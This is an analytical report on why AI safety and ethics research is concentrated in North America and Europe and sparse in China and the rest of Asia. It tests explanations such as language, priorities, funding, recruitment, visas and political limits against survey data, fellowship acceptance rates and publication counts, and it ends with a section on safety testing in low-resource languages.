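An older survey allows a better comparison by origin. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) responded. Each respondent rated the importance of managing five issues, drawn at random from a list of 13, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The table groups average ratings by where respondents took their first degrees, with China included in Asia.

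| Issue | North America | Europe | Asia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI aligned with human values | 2.18 | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.53 |
| Critical failures of AI systems | 2.55 | 2.50 | 2.65 | 2.58 |
| Surveillance | 2.52 | 2.81 | 2.39 | 2.10 |
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.70 | 2.61 | 2.51 | 2.39 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.27 | 2.01 | 2.28 | 2.34 |

Respondents from Asia rated alignment higher than those from North America or Europe, the opposite of what the priorities explanation predicts. Each regional average comes from only 31 to 63 people, and each Chinese average from 22 to 27. With 13 issues to compare, the gap on alignment could easily be due to chance. But the ratings show no sign that Asian researchers cared less about it.

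Respondents were also asked how much priority AI safety research should have compared with the present, and 68% wanted it to have more. In a similar survey in 2016, just under half did, although that survey defined safety differently. After adjusting for workplace and other characteristics, respondents with American and Asian first degrees gave nearly the same answer, differing by 0.09 on a scale from −2 to 2. The margin of error is about 0.4, so the survey could have missed a modest difference but probably not a large one.

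The explanation works better for ethics. The gap between Europe and Asia on surveillance is too large to dismiss as chance. Respondents with Chinese degrees also slightly favoured colleagues developing surveillance technology for intelligence agencies, while those with American degrees slightly opposed it. Those with Chinese degrees rated bias in criminal justice somewhat lower than those with American degrees did, but they rated bias in hiring no lower, so they weren't indifferent to fairness in general.

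Trust may be part of the reason, since a researcher who trusts technology companies has less reason to join an organisation that investigates them. On another scale from 0 to 3, respondents with Chinese degrees rated their trust in Chinese technology companies at 1.29 on average, compared with 0.46 for those with American degrees. They also trusted Western companies more, at 1.56 compared with 1.16.

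The best objection to the finding on alignment is that the survey reached the wrong people. About 39% of respondents had a first degree from Asia, but only 12% worked there, and very few worked in China. Those who emigrated may have taken on the concerns of their new colleagues. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and almost anyone can agree that AI should be safe and trustworthy. These are good reasons not to treat the results as representative of Chinese opinion in 2026, but they are not evidence that researchers in China rank safety lower. The second-hand reports from 2025 are only weak evidence of that.

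A new survey of authors at Chinese institutions would help a great deal, but it would need to describe specific risks instead of asking about *anquan* in general.

### Unfamiliarity or disagreement

Only 3% of the machine learning researchers in the 2019 survey said they weren't familiar with AI safety at all. The survey's definition was broad and included making models more robust and easier to interpret.

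Many AI researchers know little about the specific arguments for AI risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. A third of respondents had never heard of the AI alignment problem or knew only the name. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is hard to reconcile with the 37% who knew at least a little about it.

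Someone who doesn't know a term may still know the idea behind it, such as the worry that an AI system would resist being switched off. About 40% of the respondents also knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, an established statistical tool.

Field found that the least familiar respondents were also the least concerned. Reading the arguments may have persuaded people, but those who were already worried may also have read more. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, whose members would be both familiar with the arguments and concerned.

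Disagreement is also common. In the same survey, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, and translation is unlikely to change their view that the risks are overstated.

Writing style can put off native speakers too. Field cites about 100 interviews from 2022 in which machine learning researchers preferred technical material by their peers to more philosophical writing. A safety paper with experiments might therefore reach more of them than a well-translated essay.

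Familiarity differs somewhat by origin. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents with American first degrees averaged 2.48 on a scale from 0 to 4, and those with Chinese first degrees averaged 1.98. The groups had only 56 and 42 people, but a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Europeans averaged 2.12, slightly below the 2.16 for Asia as a whole, yet Europe has far more safety organisations, so familiarity alone can't explain where the organisations are.

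Neither explanation fits the respondents with Chinese degrees well. They knew somewhat less about safety research than the Americans did, but they rated alignment at least as important. Some researchers in China may accept the arguments but work on something else, perhaps because they can't find a supervisor or a job in AI safety.

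## Explanations from money, relocation, visas and recruitment

Researchers who read English easily and accept the arguments about AI risk may still find no way into AI safety. A machine learning graduate in Kathmandu, for example, would need a training place, funding while she learns and a job afterwards, and most of the people who can offer these work in the San Francisco Bay Area or Britain.

### Hearing of the field and taking a course

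Some potential researchers may never have heard of AI safety. *AI Safety Nepal*, a funding appeal on Manifund for a course in Nepal, says the field "is not known to many".

Until recently, few machine learning researchers anywhere knew much about AI safety. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39% of the nearly 100 researchers Vael Gates interviewed around 2022 had heard of AI alignment. In Field's 2025 survey, about two thirds knew at least a little about it. The samples differ, so awareness may have grown less than these figures suggest.

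The way programmes advertise can also keep outsiders away. ARENA, a five-week course in London on the machine learning skills needed for safety work, advertises in "relatively narrow channels", including the 80,000 Hours job board and its own mailing list. It does this to reach people who already know something about AI safety. That makes applications easier to screen, but a graduate who doesn't already follow the field may not see the advert.

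Introductory courses are much easier to get into. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that over 10,000 people have taken its free online courses, but doesn't list the countries they live in. Many people who sign up for such courses don't finish. One small course in winter 2023 had 118 applicants, of whom 63 attended at least one session, 30 completed the course and fewer than five submitted a project.

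Those who finish mostly want a job, an internship or a fellowship. In an older survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals, another introductory course, only two of 61 respondents planned to seek funding of their own. The number of available positions therefore matters a lot. Of 24 people at a Condor Camp event in South Africa in November 2024, about eight applied for entry-level positions. All of them passed the initial screening, but only two reached the later stages, according to the organisers' report on Manifund.

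### Selective fellowships

The usual next step is a fellowship, in which participants work on a research project with an experienced mentor. The largest is SPAR, a remote programme run by the nonprofit Kairos (2026). A graduate could also apply to MATS, to GovAI's three-month fellowship, or to a newer programme in Cape Town described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. ARENA is a taught course, but it is about as selective as the fellowships.

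| Programme | Location | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, latest 2026 round | Remote | 6,000 | over 500 | at least 8% |
| MATS | Berkeley, London or remote | – | 120 in summer 2026 | 4–7% |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | London | 571 | 35 | 6% |
| Cooperative AI, 2026 | Cape Town | over 1,000 | 10 | about 1% |
| GovAI, 2025 | London and Washington | 18,000 | 81 | under 0.5% |

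MATS and the Cooperative AI Foundation publish their acceptance rates. The other rates are calculated from the numbers of applications and places. The number of MATS places comes from MATS's *Summer 2026*, and the number of Cape Town applications comes from Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025).

Competition has grown quickly. SPAR had only 2,400 applications six months earlier. Kairos says that many of the additional applications were weak, but that the number of strong ones also rose. GovAI received nearly twice as many applications in 2025 as in 2024, but it more than doubled its places, so its acceptance rate rose slightly, from about 0.37% to 0.45%.

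Applicants outside the hubs sometimes suspect that their location counts against them. One person from Africa, writing in an online discussion of the field's diversity, wondered about this after a series of rejections. But rejection is normal for everyone at these rates. If an applicant has a 5% chance at each of ten programmes, and the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is

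$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so most such applicants would get nothing, even in Berkeley. Acceptance rates by country, ideally for applicants with similar experience, would be much better evidence than individual stories. None of these programmes seems to publish them.

Little information is available on where successful applicants come from. ARENA's 2026 participants came from Britain, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina. MATS (2026) reports that about half of its fellows are international, but that could include both a Canadian at Stanford and someone applying from Kathmandu.

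The Cape Town programme had fellows from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Its applicants included people from Oxford and Stanford, which shows that a fellowship outside the hubs can attract applicants from inside them. It accepted a smaller share of applicants than MATS did.

### References and introductions

MATS tells applicants that strong references from known researchers, professors or other reputable professionals are significant signals. A graduate in Kathmandu could get one from a professor there, but mentors in Berkeley are more likely to know and trust a colleague from Redwood Research. She could make up for this with a good paper or blog post, which MATS also recommends. SPAR may help more, since it could give her a research project and a mentor who knows the field.

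Kairos is trying to make recommendations more systematic by building Talent Commons, a database in which organisations share information about applicants and past participants in their programmes, with those people's consent. Kairos wants it to become the standard place to look for recruits. This could help someone who has impressed one organisation but knows nobody at the others. But the first organisations to test it are in the United States, so for now it is likely to help people who are already close to the hubs.

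Working in the same building also leads to introductions. ARENA's participants said they learnt most about the wider field over lunch and dinner at LISA, the shared office in London. Two of the 26 were in hiring processes that resulted directly from being there. Six others had full-time safety jobs lined up before the course began, so those jobs can't be credited to it.

### Moving for a place or a job

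ARENA requires participants to come to London, although it pays for their travel, food and accommodation. Of the 35 people it selected in 2026, eight were unable to attend because of "personal circumstances". That is 23% of those selected, a large loss after such a competitive process. ARENA doesn't say how many had visa trouble and how many had a job or family they couldn't leave. (It also gives the number of offers as 30 in one place, but 35 fits better with the 27 who started.)

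MATS covers even more of the cost. It says it pays fellows $19,200 and covers their housing, food and travel. The cost of moving should therefore not stop our graduate once she has a place, but the length of the stay might. The main programme lasts 12 weeks, and about three quarters of fellows continue for another 6–12 months. She might have to leave home for a year without knowing whether a permanent job would follow or where it would be.

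Remote work would avoid this, but many jobs still require people to live in a hub. In the 2024 job-board count, more than two thirds of the jobs were in San Francisco or London. Kairos lets its staff work remotely but pays more in the main hubs. Its senior jobs have a base salary of $140,000–195,000, or up to $270,000 in the Bay Area. Even the base salary would buy a great deal in Kathmandu, so the supplement probably does more to cover Californian rents than to attract people there.

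### Visas

A researcher who needs a visa to attend a short programme has little time to get one. ARENA announced its decisions on 15 April 2026 for a course starting on 25 May, less than six weeks later. FAccT's organisers gave authors about ten weeks that year, and MATS allows roughly two to three months.

Some programmes have tried to work around the problem. MATS covers the J-1, an American visa for exchange visitors, and offers its London office to people who can't get an American visa in time (*Frequently Asked Questions*). Impact Academy's *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* (2024) similarly offered space in shared offices at AI safety hubs. These arrangements are more useful to a German whose American paperwork is late than to a Nepali who would also need a British visa.

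Visas also affect where new programmes should go. Supporters of a MATS-like programme in India have asked whether a country that admits foreigners more easily would be a better location. India would be convenient for the largest group of likely applicants, but a country with easier entry could serve people from many more places.

The best survey of how visas affect AI researchers covered conference authors in 2019 and is now dated. Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) analysed its immigration questions in *Skilled and Mobile*. Respondents named the countries they had a greater than 25% chance of moving to within three years, and said whether visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to research where they lived. The figures for China come from *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

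| Country | Non-residents who might move there | Residents who called visas a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 44% |
| Canada | 28% | 29% |
| China | 10% | 16% |

The countries that attracted the most researchers also had the most complaints about visas. Their rules may have been stricter, but Zwetsloot and colleagues note that people may complain less about visas where employers have less need of foreign researchers. Only the American figure is based on a large group, with 209 respondents compared with 54 in Britain and just over 20 each in Canada and China.

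When choosing where to move, 91% of respondents considered professional opportunities important, compared with 47% for ease of immigration. Visas therefore seem to have mattered less than jobs in where people wanted to go. But everyone in the survey had already published at a leading conference, and only people already living in the United States answered the questions about American visas, so those answers would not include anyone a consulate had turned away.

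The 2019 percentages are a poor guide to what our graduate would face in 2026, partly because visa rules soon changed. In June 2020 the United States suspended new H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers, and Britain was introducing a points-based system the same year.

Recent evidence from conferences such as FAccT and IJCAI is less systematic. It confirms that visa problems exist, but measuring how unequally they affect people would require refusal rates by nationality. Partnership on AI's *Visa Laws, Policies and Practices* recommends that governments stop using nationality as a barrier for highly skilled applicants and base security refusals on specific, credible threats. That would help a Nepali or Iranian engineer who raises no security concerns, though officials might still disagree about which threats are credible.

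### Chinese researchers in the United States

Political tension and visa trouble have given Chinese researchers more reason to hesitate about the United States. But American AI companies still employ many of them, and most of the established researchers Sheehan and Zhuang traced had stayed.

This evidence covers AI research in general. Suspicion could be a bigger obstacle in AI safety, where some jobs involve testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities or protecting them from theft. An employer that trusted a Chinese engineer to improve a chatbot might hesitate to show her a list of the chatbot's security weaknesses. A simple test would be to compare the share of Chinese staff in safety teams with the share in the rest of the same companies.

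MATS accepts all nationalities, so formal rules are not the obstacle there. Many Chinese researchers may also prefer to go home. In the 2019 survey, 53% of respondents abroad with a first degree from China said they might move to China, compared with about 5% of those with a first degree from elsewhere.

### One dominant funder

Nearly every stage of this route depends on philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is much larger than the other funders. The 2026 study of conference papers found that 120 safety papers credited it. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

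The 120 papers are about 5% of the safety papers whose full text the team could get, but about 20% of the roughly 600 with a known tie to a safety organisation or funder. Coefficient Giving therefore has far more influence on who joins the safety network than on who publishes about safety. The 20% may be too low, because someone who took part in a programme funded by Coefficient Giving might thank only the programme.

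One grant illustrates Coefficient Giving's influence on recruitment. In 2026 Kairos announced that the foundation would give it $50 million over two years. Kairos uses its money to support university groups, run SPAR, hold workshops and build Talent Commons. A student could hear about AI safety from a campus group, do her first research project and get recommended for a job, all with money from the same foundation. Kairos also thanks Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans.

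This makes the funder's priorities unusually important. If it favours students at top universities, a self-taught engineer in Lagos has few other funders to apply to. But a large funder can also quickly give more people access to the field. SPAR has grown fivefold under Kairos, and people can join it from anywhere. Kairos also plans to pay regional organisers who would each support several university groups.

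Nobody seems to have added up AI safety grants by recipients' country, and such a total could mislead. It would presumably count the whole $50 million as American, even though some of the money will support students and organisers abroad. A grant to a London office can also pay for a visitor from Brazil. It would be better to record where the people who benefit lived before they applied.

The Cape Town fellowship shows that other sources can pay for a programme outside the hubs. Its funders included the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the company Lambda supplied computing power. But it had only ten places, while SPAR has hundreds. China's limits on foreign funding would make such support much harder to arrange in Beijing.

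AI ethics depends less than AI safety on any one donor, because several large foundations support ethics organisations and universities pay most ethics researchers. The Deep Learning Indaba also has many donors, so its meeting could go ahead if one withdrew. An AI safety programme that lost Coefficient Giving's funding might have to close.

### Remote places and the example of machine learning

The strongest reason to doubt these explanations is that people can already get around most of the obstacles. Introductory courses are free and online, SPAR is remote, and fellowships pay for flights and housing. OpenAI's fellowship for outside safety researchers, which began in September 2026, lets fellows work from a workspace in Berkeley or remotely, according to *Safety Fellowship*.

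But most remote places are at the start of the route into the field. In 2025 GovAI had 81 fellows in London and Washington, while only 16 people completed its remote policy course. BlueDot Impact teaches online, but it moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and runs in-person programmes to give people the context and connections they need to get started. Our graduate could learn a great deal from Kathmandu and still have to move to get a job.

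Machine learning is a harder test of the visa explanation because its researchers deal with the same consulates. Most NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degrees abroad, so the American visa system, however frustrating, has evidently let in many foreign researchers. Those who now live near Berkeley or San Francisco could join a safety organisation without moving, although some would need permission to change employers.

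Defenders of the visa explanation can reply that the two fields recruit differently. A machine learning researcher often arrives as a doctoral student, at a university whose staff handle visas every day, and has several years to find a job. A safety fellowship may last only a few weeks, and a nonprofit with ten employees may never have hired anyone from abroad. This reply is good for small organisations such as those in Berkeley, but weaker for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which can hire foreign safety researchers the same way they hire other engineers.

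## Testing the explanations against each other

The uneven geography of AI safety and ethics has six possible explanations: language, priorities, funding and recruitment, visas, Chinese career rewards, and Chinese political limits. Several may be true at once, but they predict losses at different stages and in different countries, so some should fit the evidence better than others.

### What each explanation predicts

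The table shows what losses to expect if each explanation were the main one. The last column covers Chinese researchers already working in the United States or Britain, because moving there removes only some of the obstacles.

| Explanation | Machine learning | Choosing safety or ethics | Joining networks | Chinese researchers already abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Small loss | Small loss for safety, larger for ethics | Large loss where people speak little English | Small loss |
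| Priorities | No loss | Large loss | Little further loss | Loss continues if their views don't change |
| Funding and recruitment | Small loss | Small loss | Large loss far from the hubs | Little loss, unless recruiters rely on friends |
| Visas | Loss where consulates refuse many students | No loss | Large loss for the same nationalities | Little loss |
| Chinese career rewards | No loss | Loss only for work that ranked venues don't publish | Large loss, but only in China | No loss |
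| Chinese political limits | No loss | Loss on sensitive subjects | Large loss, but only in China | Little loss |

Five of the six explanations predict a large loss at the stage where people join networks, so the small number of Chinese people in safety organisations doesn't favour any one of those five over the others. Better evidence comes from the topics researchers choose, from other countries, and from Chinese researchers abroad.

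### China from stage to stage

China's representation ratio for safety articles is 0.48 by ETO's count. The country has 12% of those articles but only about 4% of the staff on McAleese's list of safety organisations, which gives a second ratio:

$$\frac{4}{12} \approx 0.33$$

China's share falls by about half when researchers choose topics, and the remainder falls by two thirds when they join organisations. On these figures, the largest proportional drop in AI safety comes at the last stage.

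That result is fragile because McAleese's list omits many Chinese groups. The two losses would be equal if China had 5.8% of the staff, or about 65 people instead of 45, and two or three university groups could easily account for the other 20. The last stage is probably the worst one if the network means only the people whom funders, fellowships and employers in the hubs know about. It may not be if the network includes every doctoral student in Shanghai who describes her work as AI safety.

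Effective altruism, which supplied many of the field's early staff, has few members in China. In the comments on Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, Moss's team said that about 7% of members were in low- and middle-income countries. Brazil, India, China and the Philippines together made up about half of that group, so China's share must be below about 3.5%.

In AI ethics the drop comes earlier and is steeper. Chinese institutions have about 37% of NeurIPS authors, but not one author on the 75 papers in the 2024 FAccT sample. A newer study helps to separate the topic from the conference. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, sorted 692 papers on AI bias into five subjects. First authors in China wrote 51 of them, or 7%, but their share varied enormously:

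| Subject | Papers | Chinese share of first authors |
|---|---|---|
| General fairness | 319 | 1.3% |
| Health | 115 | 4.3% |
| Graph-based methods | 38 | 10.5% |
| Language models | 151 | 17.2% |
| Recommender systems | 69 | 17.4% |

Language is a poor explanation for this pattern, because a paper on bias in language models must also be in English to reach the same databases. Priorities and career rewards both explain it better. Work on recommender systems is useful to Chinese companies and is published at ordinary technical conferences, whereas general fairness research often starts from American law and data.

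But part of the difference may come from how Shrestha and colleagues collected the papers. They searched FAccT's proceedings as well as the large databases, and FAccT papers are probably most common in the general category. China's 1.3% could therefore be partly due to its absence from FAccT.

### Why the shares don't multiply

Multiplying the two safety ratios gives 0.48 × 0.33 ≈ 0.16. This would be a Chinese researcher's chance of reaching the network relative to everyone else's only if all the shares described the same people. They don't, because ETO counts articles and McAleese counts staff. A professor in Beijing with 20 safety articles adds 20 to ETO's total and perhaps nothing to McAleese's. Nearly half the people on McAleese's list also do policy or other non-technical work, and many of them were never in machine learning.

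Denominators cause even more trouble. India has 4% of the world's safety articles. It also has 10% of AI articles but only 0.5% of first authors at NeurIPS 2025, so its ratio could be either of these:

$$\frac{4}{10} = 0.4 \qquad \frac{4}{0.5} = 8$$

India looks heavily underrepresented in one calculation and heavily overrepresented in the other. Only the first, 0.4, is a proper ratio, because both of its numbers come from ETO. But it compares safety research with a very large and mostly applied literature, so it is weaker evidence against the language explanation than it first appears.

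A real calculation would require a study that follows one group of people, and none seems to exist. Such a study could start with 1,000 new NeurIPS authors from each country, then record how many later published on safety and how many of those went on to take a fellowship or job in the field.

### Six countries for comparison

Germany, France, Japan and South Korea are democracies with strong machine learning research, and most people there don't speak English at home. Singapore and India use English widely in science. The table shows how well each country is represented, with China for comparison. The FAccT column uses the 2024 sample. The last column is an original count, by employer, of the 33 people who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

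| Country | Ratio for safety articles | FAccT first authors, of 75 | Report writers, of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.3 | 8 | 2 |
| France | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| South Korea | at most 0.64 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Singapore | – | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| India | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

East Asia and the Pacific had only one first author in the FAccT sample, so Japan, South Korea and Singapore had at most one between them.

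The clearest contrast is between Europe and Asia. Explanations that apply only to China can't account for Japan or South Korea. Germany does well on every measure, and had 7.0% of respondents to the *EA Survey 2024*, about twice its share of first authors at NeurIPS. Language could explain the contrast only through differences in fluency, and Germans generally speak much better English than the Japanese.

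Recruitment explains the contrast at least as well. Berlin and Paris are a short trip from London, and Europe has more people who can introduce a newcomer to the field. In many countries, 40–80% of the survey's respondents belonged to a local effective altruism group, compared with 22% in the United States and 26% in Britain. This suggests that local groups often recruit people outside the main hubs. But Elsey and Moss warn that group leaders may encourage members to answer the survey, which would inflate those percentages.

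Different priorities might explain some of the American lead, but they don't explain why Europe is better represented in the network than Asia. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, those with North American first degrees gave significantly higher odds of advanced AI turning out extremely badly than those with European or Asian ones. If such views decided who joins the network, Europe should be about as poorly represented as Asia.

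Japan and South Korea have joined the field mainly through their governments. Staff from both countries' AI safety institutes contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A ministry can create an institute without waiting for a research community to grow. Neither case can show whether weak English or a lack of recruiters keeps other Japanese and Korean researchers out of the field, because both countries have both problems.

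Singapore comes closer to separating the explanations, because people there work in English. It has 165 of the most-cited safety articles in ETO's data, or 3% of the total, and Nanyang Technological University contributed to 75 of them. Singapore also has 2.7% of first authors at NeurIPS. These shares come from different sources, but they don't suggest a shortage of safety research. Yet South East Asia had few respondents to the effective altruism survey, and nobody at a Singaporean institution helped write the 2026 report. Researchers in Singapore seem to publish on safety without joining the communities that supply the network's staff, as the recruitment explanation predicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because a country of about six million people would have few respondents anyway.

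Singapore's meetings also show that Chinese researchers will take part when organisers invite them somewhere convenient. Xue Lan of Tsinghua helped plan the 2025 conference behind *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed alongside people from OpenAI and the UK's safety institute. Four people from Shanghai AI Laboratory and one from CAICT, the Chinese state think tank, contributed to the 2026 edition. Their participation is evidence against the idea that Chinese scientists aren't interested. But the organisers chose the participants, and many were senior, so it is weak evidence about graduate students.

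India publishes science in English and its output of safety articles is growing fast, but it has hardly any presence in the networks. Its main loss seems to come well before that stage, since it had only 28 first authors at NeurIPS 2025. Many of its best researchers also leave. In 2019, 11% of NeurIPS researchers at American institutions had a first degree from India, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Those who remain in India do study bias. They were first authors on 20 of the 692 papers in Shrestha's study, or 3%, about six times their share at NeurIPS. India's case therefore fits explanations based on money, training and emigration better than those based on language or priorities.

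### Where visas and travel limits fit

Visa refusals don't follow the same pattern as the shortage of people in safety networks. Shorelight (2023), a company that recruits international students for American universities, studied refusals of the main US student visa between 2015 and 2022. The refusal rate for South Americans rose from 10% to 24%. African countries had the highest rates throughout, starting at 44% in 2015. China was one of the few exceptions to a pattern of refusals across much of the world.

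Visas therefore explain Africa's absence better than they explain China's. They also exclude people earlier than in the usual account, because an African graduate who can't get a student visa may never reach an American doctoral programme in machine learning, let alone a safety fellowship.

Chinese citizens may face barriers other than student visas. MATS has found it hard to bring Chinese scholars to the United States because of visa restrictions, according to one online comment. Beijing may also stop some people from leaving. *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (Park, 2026) describes how researchers, founders and executives at private Chinese AI firms reportedly face travel restrictions, with some of the most prominent needing government approval to go abroad. But the earliest reports of such pressure date from March 2025, long after safety networks had formed without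 many Chinese members, and most Chinese safety researchers work at universities or state laboratories rather than private firms.

### Chinese researchers in the United States and Britain

Chinese engineers who already live in San Francisco don't need to move, publish for a promotion committee in Beijing or register a charity under Chinese law. If they enter AI safety as often as their colleagues, the obstacles must lie mostly in China or in emigrating. If they enter less often, the cause must be something that remains after they emigrate, such as their priorities, difficulty with informal English, recruitment through friends, or employers' distrust.

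About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2025 had a first degree from China, up from 27% in 2019. There seem to be no public data on the origins of safety authors, staff or fellows in the United States or Britain, so the two fields can't be compared. The machine learning figure for Britain is also missing.

The closest surveys asked other questions:

- Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and found 47% in North America and 44% in Europe. That leaves about eight people everywhere else. They asked where people work, so a Chinese postdoc in Toronto counts as North American.
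- Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, covered the demographics and personalities of about 125 alignment researchers. They asked something about geography too, but the one difference they later singled out was between people in cities and people elsewhere.
- MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* tracks applicants' race but not their nationality. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, yet MATS considers most of the racial groups too small to compare reliably. Race would be a poor substitute anyway, since it doesn't distinguish a Tsinghua graduate from a Chinese American who grew up in Ohio.

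The country where researchers in this field work is an especially bad guide to where they come from. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, 49% of the 538 AI researchers who gave a region of origin came from Asia.

Effective altruism offers a rough proxy. Only 12.4% of the movement's American respondents originally came from another country. Even if every one of them had come from China, they would make up about a third of the share that Chinese graduates have among American NeurIPS authors:

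$$\frac{12.4}{35} \approx 0.35$$

Recruiting through this community would therefore bring in few Chinese people, even in Berkeley and without visa rules. The comparison is imperfect because most effective altruists aren't machine learning researchers, many safety researchers aren't effective altruists, and the survey asked about origin rather than where people earned their first degrees. The British community is more international, with 34% from abroad, so recruitment there might be less skewed.

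A team could run the proper test in a few weeks. *Whose Safety?* already covers 2,182 safety papers, so the team could pick 300 of the papers' authors at American institutions and look up their first degrees, as MacroPolo did for NeurIPS. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to tell 35% from 25%. Fellowships would be almost as easy to study, because one analyst has already used more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships to trace people's careers.

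A low figure would still need interpreting. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Someone with that experience might avoid a field that works closely with security officials, even if she cared about its problems. Application data would help, since distrust by employers should lead to rejections and different priorities to fewer applications.

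### How much confidence each explanation deserves

None of the six explanations accounts well for China's low ratio for safety articles, since Japan's and India's ratios are about as low and researchers don't need a visa or a safety funder to write the papers. The ranking below is therefore about why so few people from China and the rest of Asia are in safety networks.

1. Funding and recruitment deserve moderately high confidence. They fit Singapore, the contrast between Germany and Japan, and the narrow origins of the American effective altruism community. Data on Chinese researchers abroad could still overturn this.
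2. Chinese political limits deserve high confidence as a reason why China has few independent safety organisations, but low confidence as a reason why few Chinese individuals join foreign ones. The number of organisations doing promising work in and with China has also grown since 2018, according to 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, so the limits aren't absolute.
3. Language deserves moderate confidence as an extra obstacle in Japan, South Korea and China, mainly in conversation. It explains little about India or Singapore.
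4. Visas deserve low to moderate confidence for China. They would rank near the top for Africa, where they probably block people before they have published anything.
5. Chinese career rewards deserve low confidence. The idea is plausible and fits the bias papers, but nobody has tested it, and it can't explain the rest of Asia.
6. Priorities deserve low confidence for AI safety, because surveys don't show Asian researchers caring less about it than Europeans. For AI ethics they would rank higher, perhaps second to recruitment, given how rarely Chinese researchers work on general fairness.

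## How location affects which questions get studied

Where researchers live affects which problems they notice, what data they can get, what their reviewers expect and what their funders want. For example, a researcher in Kano who asks a chatbot about local goods in Hausa can notice a dangerous answer that researchers in San Francisco would be unlikely to look for. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which one of OpenAI's open models gave Hausa speakers answers describing toxic local products as safe for people.

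The amount of available data can determine which languages researchers test first. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness for safety tests, based on how well existing datasets cover each language and how well current models handle it. Starting with the most ready languages makes sense because testing a model in a language it can barely write reveals little about its safeguards. But speakers of the languages with the least data will wait longest for these tests, and they may have the weakest protection.

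The evidence on reviewers is weaker. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, found that safety papers on other languages were more likely than those on English to appear in workshops, which are usually less prestigious than the main conferences. They suggest that reviewers may prefer work on English, but this is a guess. Workshops also attract early work and specialists in particular languages, and only rejection rates could show which explanation is right. About half of the papers that studied only English never named the language, so reviewers evidently let researchers treat English as the default.

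Funders also seem to affect which questions get studied. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that the languages with the most safety tests written by native speakers, such as Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, tend to be those in which institutions have invested. But funders can also support work that researchers have already started, as happened with Masakhane, so this pattern doesn't show that funders chose the topic.

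### How many safety studies go beyond English

Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, published from 2020 to 2024 at the main language-processing conferences and their workshops. In these papers, researchers studied Chinese about a tenth as often as English, and the gap between English and other languages was growing. The review could easily have missed relevant papers that don't use those words in the abstract, such as one on hate speech in Amharic.

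Safety datasets are similarly imbalanced. An earlier survey found that 113 of 144 (78.5%) were only in English, according to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026).

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 studies that covered 111 languages in total. Chinese appeared 22 times, while Burmese and Tagalog appeared once each. Italian came third, ahead of Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, although each of those has several times as many speakers. This order might reflect where researchers and their data are located, since the number of people at risk can't explain it.

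A "low-resource" language is one with little digital text, however many people speak it. Bengali often counts as one despite its roughly 230 million native speakers. Mustafa and Wu found that only seven of 27 safety benchmarks focused on such languages, compared with nine of ten benchmarks that measure general ability. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because they included the ability benchmarks as examples of good methods, and most of those come from projects on African, Indian or Latin American languages.

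Lemofouet and colleagues name only three benchmarks for African languages. One covers refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, another tests truthfulness, and the third, *UbuntuGuard* (2026), tests guardrails, which are separate models that check for harmful content.

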